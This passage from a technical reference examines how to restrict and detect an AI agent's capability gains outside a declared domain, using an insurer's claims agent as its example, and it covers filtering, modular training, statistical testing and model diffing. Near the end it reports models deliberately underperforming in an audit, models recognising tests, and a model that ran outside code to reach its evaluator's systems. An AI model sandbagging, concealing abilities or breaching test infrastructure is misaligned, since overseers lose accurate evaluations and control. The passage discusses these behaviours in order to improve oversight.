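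Filtering whole documents is imprecise, though, because a page on farming may include two sentences on disease. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) therefore removed individual tokens, trying to remove medicine while keeping biology. Its largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, did as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Removing whole documents instead gave a figure of about one thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, slightly worse than usual on biology, and no worse in other sciences or the humanities.

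A model can learn a lot from scraps of text. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up basic French from occasional French phrases in English documents. Claim files contain many scraps of medicine and law, so an insurer that removed every file on another subject from its retraining data would still teach the agent some of both.

Filtering and scoping can support each other. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. A model that had never seen medical tokens refused about twice as many medical questions as an unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more of the others. It probably only had to tell familiar questions from unfamiliar ones. But the filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily permit one medical subject and forbid another.

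The insurer would have to filter out every subject outside the declared domain, not just one as O'Brien and colleagues did. But the agent needs some of those subjects for its work, such as enough medicine to follow a report on whiplash. Much of the spillover in the training experiments also seemed to come from habits such as checking for omissions. Those habits appear in writing on every subject, so filtering by subject could not pick them out.

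Filtering might still reduce spillover indirectly. If the model that Ritchie and colleagues trained on office work had never seen code, it would have had no programming knowledge to apply to software repairs, however careful it became. But it also could not have written its own invoice scripts. None of these filtering experiments measured whether removing a subject from the training data reduces spillover from later training.

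### Giving each subject its own part of the network

Filters depend on labels, which contain mistakes. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a method that can tolerate some of these mistakes. In training, each example produces a gradient, a set of small corrections to the model's weights. Gradient routing applies the corrections from text on a chosen subject to a reserved part of the network. The developer can later delete that part, and with it most of what the model learned about the subject.

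Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, used a refined version to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. The reserved part consisted of one of 32 attention heads in each layer and 64 of 4,096 hidden units. While the model trained on biology articles, only the reserved part could change. The researchers switched that part off for some of the other articles so that the rest of the network learned to work without it.

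Deleting the reserved part left the model worse at biology than models trained on filtered data, at any given level of general knowledge. The model also kept more chemistry and medicine than one trained on strictly filtered data, because the strict filter had removed those neighbouring subjects along with biology. The method needed about 6% more computation to reach the same general knowledge.

Much of the advantage comes from unlabelled examples. Shilov and colleagues showed this by training a smaller model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with the aim of removing the Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the part of the model reserved for Spanish, it knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. Once labelled examples have made the reserved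 part good at Spanish, unlabelled Spanish mostly changes that part too. Less Spanish leaked into the rest of the network in larger models, though the largest tested had only 64 million weights.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once and to models with up to 5 billion weights. The network has a core that is always active and a removable module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The developer can switch on any combination of modules, so one training run yields sixteen versions of the model. Each version resembles one of Mateusz's specifications, with a list of subjects to keep and a list to exclude. For the five versions the researchers compared directly, training separate models on filtered data would have taken five times the computation.

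Roland and colleagues measure how much of a removed subject a model retains by finding the point in training at which an ordinary model was equally good at it. When half of the training data had no labels, models trained with their method handled the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for filtering. These figures may overstate what the models retained, because the measure is based on predicting text, and a small model can predict much of a virology paper from its general knowledge of English. Removal had a greater effect in larger models.

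Lisp stood in for a company's private code. The core had learned from many other programming languages, so removing the Lisp module takes away one language but leaves the ability to program. A module for all code would be a harder test, because code and ordinary text overlap much more. Roland and colleagues concede that when a wanted and an unwanted ability overlap substantially, no method may be able to separate them cleanly.

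An insurer cannot add such modules to a finished model. The supplier would have to choose their subjects before the initial training, and it is unlikely to reserve a module for motor claims. Roland and colleagues also do not know whether post-training would strengthen or weaken the separation. Until someone tests that, their modules offer little assurance that the separation would hold in an agent that retrains every week.

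### When the missing knowledge comes back

A model trained without information on a subject, or with that information removed, can still use material about it supplied in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote a thousand questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and their filtered models answered them well when given the abstracts. Shilov and colleagues expect the same of models with a deleted part. An agent regularly receives such material from its search tools, the files it opens and its own notes. If a supplier had filtered household insurance out of the training data, the claims agent could still settle a burglary claim if given the policy and a page of notes from a colleague.

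In the same test, Circuit Breakers kept models from answering even when the abstract contained the answer, because they interfere with the model's processing of the subject wherever the information comes from. However, ordinary retraining undoes them. Filters withstand that retraining but fail when the model is given a document that contains the answer. Using both would cover more cases, although an agent that reads documents and also retrains would still expose the weakness of each.

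Restoring filtered knowledge through documents can also be useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could keep sensitive knowledge out of the model, store it in a database and give only trusted users access. An insurer could combine a model that knows little about insurance with notes available only for motor claims. This comes close to Drexler's 2015 plan, in which a good learner receives a controlled supply of knowledge, but the insurer's model would still know everything that the filters had not removed.

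Another line of research, non-transferable learning, trains a model to fail outside its domain without altering the data. *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning* (2025), a survey, describes one version that targets particular forbidden domains and another that needs only the permitted one. The second resembles a declared domain. However, according to *SOPHON* (2024), existing work all dealt with classification, such as sorting images, which is much simpler than what an agent does. Deliberate retraining can undo this suppression. It can also restore filtered or deleted knowledge, though generally far more slowly.

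### Limiting what a model learns next

All of these methods fix a model's answers or abilities at one moment. A declared domain is meant to limit how abilities change later, and research on models that keep learning mostly has a different aim. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) defines continual learning in agents as improving at later tasks while preserving useful earlier abilities. This definition requires that the earlier abilities not decline, but it doesn't limit how much they may improve. In *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* (2026), an agent learned to use particular office and science programs and improved by 3% to 29% on them. Its performance on other programs held steady or rose. The paper reports this as a success and suggests that the agent had learned things that many programs share. If the agent's declared domain had covered only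 the programs it was learning to use, some of its gains on other programs might have counted as excursions.

The insurer could keep later learning in a removable part. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains while the original model stays frozen. In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026), an agent stores each lesson from a mistake in a separate adapter. It first attempts every task with the unchanged model. If that fails, it loads an old adapter if the new task is similar enough to the one that adapter was trained for, and otherwise trains a new one. The researchers wanted to protect the agent's existing abilities, and they largely succeeded except when they set the similarity threshold very low.

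The same arrangement could enforce a limit on gains. The insurer would train an adapter on motor claims and load it only for motor files, so the model would handle a tax return exactly as it did at release. Learning in the weights would then have the same guarantee as notes in a guarded store. It would also have the same weakness, because the adapter might contain a good deal of general skill, which anyone could use by slipping a contract dispute into a motor file. To decide when to load the adapter, a strict check on policy numbers would suit the insurer better than a measure of similarity, since a burglary claim is quite similar to a claim for a stolen car.

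Adapters control where a gain is available, but training that produced less spillover would be better still. The most relevant evidence on this concerns behaviour rather than ability. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) examines how far a character trait that a model learns in one domain appears in others. For each pair of domains, the amount of spread had a nearly fixed relation to how well the model had learned the trait, and this relation was about the same across model families, sizes and common training settings. Regularisation, which penalises large changes to a model, reduced the spread only by reducing the learning. Updating only the last three layers of the network did change the relation. Models trained this way could learn the trait well in its own domain with less of the harmful spread.

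In the training experiments, the same data raised a score in one model and lowered it in another, which suggests that abilities are less regular than traits. If abilities did behave like traits, the insurer would see a steady spillover ratio that no ordinary training setting could improve, and training only the last layers would be worth trying.

*BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a more selective method. Models that learn to give bad financial advice sometimes start to misbehave on other subjects too. The researchers identified internal features that drive this wider misbehaviour and constrained them during training, aiming to let the model still learn the bad advice. A similar constraint on the features behind programming might hold back gains in software. But reading a motor claim carefully probably takes the same skill as reading a lease carefully, so constraining the features behind that skill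 would hold back learning in the permitted domain as well as the forbidden one.

*Self-Specialized Teachers for Domain Post-Training* (2026) reports a version of this conflict. Its method specialises a model in one domain while keeping it close to the original elsewhere, an aim the researchers describe as "controlled change". When they held the model too close to the original, it kept its general scores but could not learn a correction that the domain required. The restraint was meant to prevent losses, but in principle it would also hinder gains, because it resists any movement away from the original answers.

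None of these projects trains a model on one domain while limiting its gains in others, then measures how much of the permitted improvement remains. Existing methods would allow such an experiment. Someone could repeat the office training by Ritchie and colleagues in several ways: with all the weights free to change, with only the last layers free, with the features behind programming constrained, and with a penalty on changes in the model's answers to software tasks. If a restricted version gained as much in office work as the unrestricted one but clearly less in software, the insurer would know that some spillover comes from the training method and is avoidable.

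## Detecting gains outside the declared domain

However the insurer trains its agent, somebody has to check the results. An inspector may ask whether the agent has been working outside motor claims or whether it has become better at work outside that domain, and answering each question requires different evidence.

The insurer can detect out-of-domain use by having its software log every file the agent opens, every program it runs and every letter it sends. A topic classifier, a small program that sorts texts by subject, can then flag a letter about a burglary even if a manager has put the burglary claim in a motor file. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, uses the term "monitoring" for this practice of examining a system's actions, outputs and other evidence to tell what it is doing.

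Gains in ability do not appear in logs. To find a gain outside the declared domain, the inspector has to test the agent before and after it learns, or examine what changed in it.

### Choosing what to test

The inspector can test only a small part of what is outside the domain, because that includes everything except motor claims. Suppose the budget allows 40 tests.

Some of the 40 should cover abilities that would be dangerous in any product. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, lists 14 capabilities that could create large-scale risks. They include cyberattack, help with biological or chemical weapons, manipulation, evading human oversight and automating AI research. The inspector could not copy the whole list, because it also includes long-term planning and tool use, which a claims agent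 is supposed to get better at.

Other tests should cover work close to the domain, where spillover is most likely. Household claims and contract disputes are close in subject, but spillover can also occur between different subjects. Performance on software repairs improved after training on office work, and Ritchie and colleagues suggest that the two make similar demands. Both involve splitting a goal into many smaller ones, combining evidence from several places, respecting constraints that affect one another, and completing long chains of steps in which an early mistake spoils the rest.

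In two of their cases, the original model lost track of a requirement while fixing a local problem. In a course-scheduling task, it rejected a statistics course because every course had to be at second-year level, but later added the same course while repairing an overloaded term. In a software task, it wrote a correct program, then broke it to satisfy an outdated test. A claims agent that learns to apply the policy's exclusions throughout a long dispute might therefore improve at both tasks, so the inspector should include long, constrained tasks from distant subjects. The experiment did not isolate which of these demands caused the gain, so they are only a guide to choosing tests.

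The remaining places should go to a random sample from a broad catalogue of tasks, because nobody can predict every gain outside the declared domain. A random sample is more likely to find widespread gains than rare ones. If the agent had improved too much at 20% of the task types in the catalogue, 20 random picks would include at least one of them 99% of the time. If it had improved too much at 5% of them, the chance would be 64%. Drawing 20 new types every quarter would raise that to 98% over a year, provided that the gains lasted. Even when the sample includes one of these task types, its test may miss the gain.

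### Who should hold the tests

Under a ceiling on gains, the insurer wants low scores outside its domain, so if the test questions leak, it could train the agent to fail them. An agent that refuses everything except motor claims would also score zero on every other test, regardless of its abilities, so the inspector needs a version without the refusals. The European Commission's code similarly gives evaluators access to the version of a model with the fewest safety measures.

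An outside body should write the tests and keep them secret. Under the code, developers may not store or analyse what passes through the model during an outside evaluation unless the evaluators agree. The claims agent might write notes about the tests, so the inspector should test a copy of it and delete the copy afterwards.

A rule for declared domains should also avoid a weakness in the code. A provider does not need outside evaluators if it can show that its model is about as safe as an earlier one, and it shows this partly with its own benchmark scores. A provider that tested carelessly could miss a gain and so avoid the outside evaluation that might have found it.

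The outside body should also be able to run a frozen copy of the agent with the weights, memory and scaffold it had at release. It could then give any test to both that copy and the current agent, including tests devised after release. If the insurer rents its model, the supplier would have to keep the old version of the model available.

Under the code, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks, and an agent that retrains every week would change about four times in that period. The inspector could run the full panel every quarter and a short automatic test after each update. The code similarly includes lighter evaluations at set points, such as a certain date or amount of training.

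### How large a gain should count

Scores vary even when nothing has changed. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran software agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks. An agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the agent and its settings. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words, and setting it to zero did not remove the variation. A two-point rise between two single runs may therefore be due to chance.

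The office-training experiment shows how much depends on the method of comparison. The calculations in this section are this reference's own, based on the published figures. SWE-Bench Pro has 731 tasks, and the model solved 20.5% of them before the training and 26.3% after. If an inspector treats the two scores as independent samples, the difference divided by its standard error, known as z, is

z = (0.263 − 0.205) / √(2 × 0.234 × 0.766 / 731) ≈ 2.6

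where 0.234 is the average of the two scores. For a single test, researchers usually accept a difference as real if z exceeds 1.96, a level that chance alone passes in one direction or the other once in 20 times. With 40 tests, chance would pass it about twice in every round. A Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the permitted error rate by the number of tests. The rate for each test falls from 5% to 0.125%, and z must exceed about 3.2. The inspector would then miss the gain in software.

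But both versions attempted the same tasks, so the inspector can compare them task by task. Tasks that both solved or both failed say nothing about a change. The trained model solved 77 tasks that the original had failed, and the totals imply that it failed about 35 that the original had solved. If nothing had changed, the two numbers should be roughly equal. The test is now

z = (77 − 35) / √(77 + 35) ≈ 4.0

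which is well above 3.2, so the inspector would catch the gain. Pairing costs nothing extra, but it requires a record of which tasks each version solved. A company that published only its two average scores would prevent this comparison.

This test shows that the score rose, but to prove a breach of the two-point ceiling, the inspector has to show that it rose by more than two points. The measured gain is 3.7 points above the ceiling, with a standard error of 1.4, so z is back to 2.6. With 40 tests, the inspector could prove that the agent had improved at software but not that it had broken the rule.

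If the regulator instead required the insurer to prove that the gain was below two points, the rule would be too strict for a test of this size. Suppose about 112 tasks changed, as in the experiment, half from failed to solved and half from solved to failed. The score would stay the same, but a gain of up to 2.4 points would still be compatible with the result at the usual 95% level, so an insurer whose agent had not improved at all could not prove that it had complied.

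The European Commission's code puts most of the burden on the provider. A provider may treat a new model as no riskier than an older one only if the new model's scores on general and dangerous capabilities are no higher, "within a negligible margin of error". The provider may ignore small gains that add no material risk, but it must leave a wide enough safety margin for measurement errors. The code doesn't specify how small the gains must be or how wide the safety margin must be.

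More attempts would reduce the uncertainty. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend running each task several times and calculating beforehand how many runs are needed. Suppose a score on 500 tasks has a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, which is typical of their results. The inspector would need about 19 runs of each version to detect a true gain of two points four times out of five, with the correction for 40 tests. That is 380,000 attempts across the 40 tests for each new version of the agent. At the length of the attempts in that study, they would use about 160 billion tokens.

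Repeated runs also can't make up for a shortage of tasks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a comparison of two set-ups on five tasks, with three attempts at each. After averaging the attempts, the researchers had only five pairs of scores, and the difference was not significant.

Enforcing a two-point ceiling on all 40 tests therefore takes a lot of testing. A more practical rule would allow gains of about five points in ordinary subjects and reserve the two-point ceiling, and most of the testing, for a few dangerous abilities.

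### Small gains over many updates

An agent that learns every week may improve a little each time. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied the opposite problem, a diagnostic program that slowly gets worse, which drug researchers call bio-creep. In one simulation, each new version was 2.5 points worse on one measure, alternating between sensitivity and specificity, and 1.25 points better on the other. Every version looked acceptable compared with the one before. When the approval policy compared each version only with the last one approved, both measures ended well below their starting points. Policies that compared each version with all those previously approved controlled this decline.

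A ceiling on gains can fail in the same way. If the agent improves at contract disputes by half a point a week, no update breaks a two-point limit, but the total after a year is 26 points. Comparing each version with the release version prevents this. Comparing it with every earlier version would be too strict for a ceiling. If the agent's score on tax returns fell by five points in spring and recovered in autumn, the recovery would count as a five-point gain over the spring version, though the agent was no better than at release.

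Frequent testing also produces more false alarms, so the inspector must require stronger evidence from each test. The table shows the smallest gain that would count as significant on a test like SWE-Bench Pro, assuming one attempt per task and as many tasks switching between pass and fail as in the office-training experiment.

| Comparisons covered by the correction | z must exceed | Smallest gain flagged, independent samples | Smallest gain flagged, same tasks paired |
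|---|---|---|---|
| One test, once | 1.96 | 4.3 points | 2.8 points |
| 40 tests, once | 3.2 | 7.1 points | 4.7 points |
| 40 tests every quarter for a year | 3.6 | 8.0 points | 5.2 points |
| 40 tests every week for a year | 4.2 | 9.3 points | 6.1 points |

Even the paired comparison would miss the 5.8-point gain from office training if tests were weekly, but it would catch the gain if they were quarterly. A steady gain would eventually pass any of these levels, because each test compares the agent with its release version, but the agent could be over its ceiling for months before then.

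Feng and colleagues offer a less rigid method than correcting for a whole year at once. The regulator sets an error budget for a rolling period. Each test uses part of the budget, which becomes available again when the test drops out of the period. If the period never ends, the budget runs out and later tests have almost no power. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that the guarantees of such methods assume the data stay the same over time. A fixed set of test tasks meets that condition, but live motor claims would not, because a hailstorm can change the mix of claims overnight.

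### Auditing training files, notes and tools

An audit of training data takes little work and can detect obvious breaches, such as household claims in the retraining files. But it can't detect an excursion. The office-training files, for example, would have passed one.

The audit is more useful for deciding what to test. If the files are mostly short claims with a fixed answer, the inspector can concentrate on testing neighbouring subjects. If they contain long disputes with many documents, the inspector should add long tasks from elsewhere, including software. Auditing notes is also more useful for choosing tests. An auditor can check that each note came from a motor claim and look for general advice, but Huang and colleagues found that even a strong model could barely predict which skills would help.

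Changes to tools are easier to interpret. If the insurer gives the agent a web browser or lets it run its own programs, the auditor can see from the scaffold's code that the agent has new abilities, but still has to test how well it uses them.

The auditor can also trace a gain to its source by swapping parts between the old and new versions. Suppose the agent has gained six points on contract disputes. The auditor reruns the test with the new weights and no notes, then with the old weights and the new notes. If the gain disappears when the notes are removed, the insurer can delete or lock away the notes and keep the retrained weights. If the gain remains, the insurer has to deal with the weights or the scaffold.

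Records of how the agent works can give early warning. In the experiment by Ritchie and colleagues, the share of software task attempts that included a formal test nearly doubled. Even in an unpaired comparison, that change has a z of about 14, so an inspector could have detected it with far fewer tasks than the gain in the score. The trained model also began testing earlier, and went back to editing after a passed test in 12.9% of attempts, up from 5.9%. An insurer could count similar habits in its claims logs, such as how often the agent compares two documents before it proposes a sum. A sharp rise would be a reason to test other subjects soon, but it would not prove a gain in any of them, because an agent can check more often without getting more answers right.

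### Comparing the model's internal activity

Researchers can also compare a model's internal activations before and after training, a method called model diffing. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) showed that training on a narrow subject can leave detectable traces in these activations even when the model processes unrelated text.

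In one study, researchers gave 10,000 random web texts to a model and a further-trained version of it. They recorded each model's activity in a middle layer for the first five tokens of each text, then averaged the difference between the two. They translated this average difference into words, and added an amplified copy of it to the further-trained model's activity while the model wrote. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the translation produced words such as "culinary", and adding the amplified difference made the model bring cake recipes into unrelated answers.

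The researchers gave this information to an AI auditor that did not know what the models had learned. After asking each model five questions, it identified the broad aim of the training in 91% of 33 cases. The best auditor without the information did so in 39%, even with 50 questions. Both auditors did worse on details, earning a high grade in 30% of cases with the information and 1% without it.

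Minder and colleagues found that mixing unrelated text into the training weakened these traces considerably, even with only a tenth as much of it as the main material. When the amounts were equal, none of the auditors averaged more than the grade for naming the general topic. Broad training of the kind that turns a raw model into a chatbot left little or no trace. An insurer that added general text to its retraining files to protect the agent's other abilities would therefore also hide much of the evidence.

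A later method copes better with mixed data. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares the scores the two models give every possible next token and collects the tokens whose scores training has raised most often. The auditor needs only these scores, not the model's internal activity. The method still found relevant words when there was twice as much unrelated text as training material. For a model trained on false facts about both cakes and Python code, it largely separated the two subjects. It also found a group of words in capitals from the headings in the training documents.

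Both methods reveal subject matter. For the claims agent, they would probably produce words about cars and bumpers, a subject the insurer has already declared. They would not show whether the agent had become better at contract disputes, but they could expose an insurer that had secretly trained its agent on tax returns.

Other methods look for changes in the features a model uses. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) build a shared dictionary of internal features for the original and the retrained model, prioritising features that changed. In ten narrowly trained models, they found features that caused the new behaviour and could weaken that behaviour by manipulating them. This is closer to what an inspector needs, because a feature for checking completeness might be visible in the same way. But the models had learned false facts, bad advice or a guessing game,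 and the experiment did not measure gains in general skill.

Changes in ability are also hard to infer from changes in weights or activity. *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization* (2026) compared a maths-trained model with a general one. The parts whose activity was most closely linked to particular abilities overlapped by only 3.8% to 5.6% with the parts whose weights had changed most. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), two fixes for unstable training both changed the model's internal representations. The more accurate version had moved outward from the original and the less accurate one inward. The direction of the change therefore seemed to matter more than its size, though this is only a correlation from one project.

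Some apparent changes come from the method of comparison. A new feature may reflect the texts researchers used to look for it, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a procedure that varies the model and the texts separately to rule this out. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a test on artificial data with known features, in which one apparent difference appeared when the dictionary was small for the number of features and disappeared when it was large. Scores from different methods also can't be ranked against each other. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) explains this for two methods, where one team measured how well its method spotted hidden triggers and the other graded descriptions of the training.

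*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) connects internal changes to ability more directly. It rebuilds the difference between an original and a trained model from interpretable parts, such as checking a result or going back a step, and measures how much of the trained model's performance those parts recover. An inspector could use this method to explain an excursion, but would first need an ordinary test to find it.

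### When the tests themselves mislead

A test can miss much of what a model can do, a problem known as weak elicitation. If the inspector tests the release version badly and the later version well, the difference looks like learning. The test set-up can affect scores more than months of training. One model tested by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 63.5% of software tasks in a simple scaffold and 34.9% in a more elaborate one.

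Comparing both versions under the same settings can still mislead. The same study tested Qwen3-32B and a version that other developers had trained further for software work. With the recommended settings and the elaborate scaffold, the trained version scored 34.4% and the original 23.9%. With the temperature at zero, the trained version scored 19.2% and the original 22.3%. An inspector who tested only at temperature zero would have concluded that the extra training had made the model slightly worse at software work.

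The inspector should therefore try several settings and compare the best result for each version. Under the European Commission's code, evaluators have to vary the scaffold, tools and computing time, and may train the model further to bring out hidden ability. A strong baseline also leaves less room for dispute over whether a gain is a new ability or an existing one that was elicited. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) urges researchers to draw this distinction.

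Contamination, which means that the model has seen the test tasks or their answers, can cause a false alarm or hide a real gain. If the answers enter the training data after release, the score rises without any gain in skill. If they were there before release, the score may start too high to rise much when skill improves. To check for either problem, the inspector can give newly written tasks to both the frozen copy and the updated model and see whether the gain is as large as on the old tasks.

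A model may also recognise that it is being tested, an ability that the European Commission's code lists among the possible sources of large-scale risk. More broadly, the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, based on its pre-release tests, that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. A model that recognises a test will not necessarily hide what it can do, but if it did, it would conceal any excursion outside its declared domain. Kocher and colleagues describe an exercise in which auditors examined five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on certain tasks. The auditors classified only one of the five correctly.

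Models may also cheat to raise their scores. In the Frontier AI Trends Report, the AI Security Institute describes a cyber test that a set-up mistake had made impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's testing systems, and set off a security alert. The institute treats its counts of cheating as minimums, because its monitor may miss some attempts. If an agent learned to cheat on software tests, an inspector might report a gain in programming that had not happened, so someone should read a sample of the successful attempts before reporting an excursion.

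### Missed excursions and false alarms

A false alarm deprives the insurer and its customers of a good update. Suppose that an update raised the share of sound settlements from 80% to 86%, and that the insurer settles 10,000 claims a quarter. Withdrawing the update for one quarter would leave about 600 more claims without a sound settlement. Frequent false alarms would also lead companies to conclude that letting agents learn is not worth the trouble, and some would return to agents that never change.

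The harm from missing a gain outside the declared domain depends on the ability. If the agent has become five points better at tax returns and nobody asks it to prepare any, the gain has little effect. A missed gain in cyberattack or AI research is much more serious, particularly if a supplier puts the same weights into thousands of products. The error also lasts, because the next round of learning starts from the version that the inspector passed.

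Testing in two stages reduces both kinds of error. The inspector first runs all 40 paired tests with the ordinary threshold of 1.96. If nothing has changed, about one test per round will show a false gain. The inspector then repeats only the flagged tests with the same number of new tasks, and reports a gain if z exceeds 1.96 again. The chance of any false alarm in a round is about 2.5%, the same as with the Bonferroni correction when only gains count. But if the true gain in software were as large as the one measured in the office-training experiment, the inspector would detect it about 96% of the time, compared with 77% for a single round with the stricter threshold.

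The regulator would still have to decide whether the agent may use the update while the second test is running. It could allow this for tax returns and contract disputes, since a few more weeks of a small gain would do little harm. For the dangerous abilities, the insurer should go back to the previous version until the result is known.
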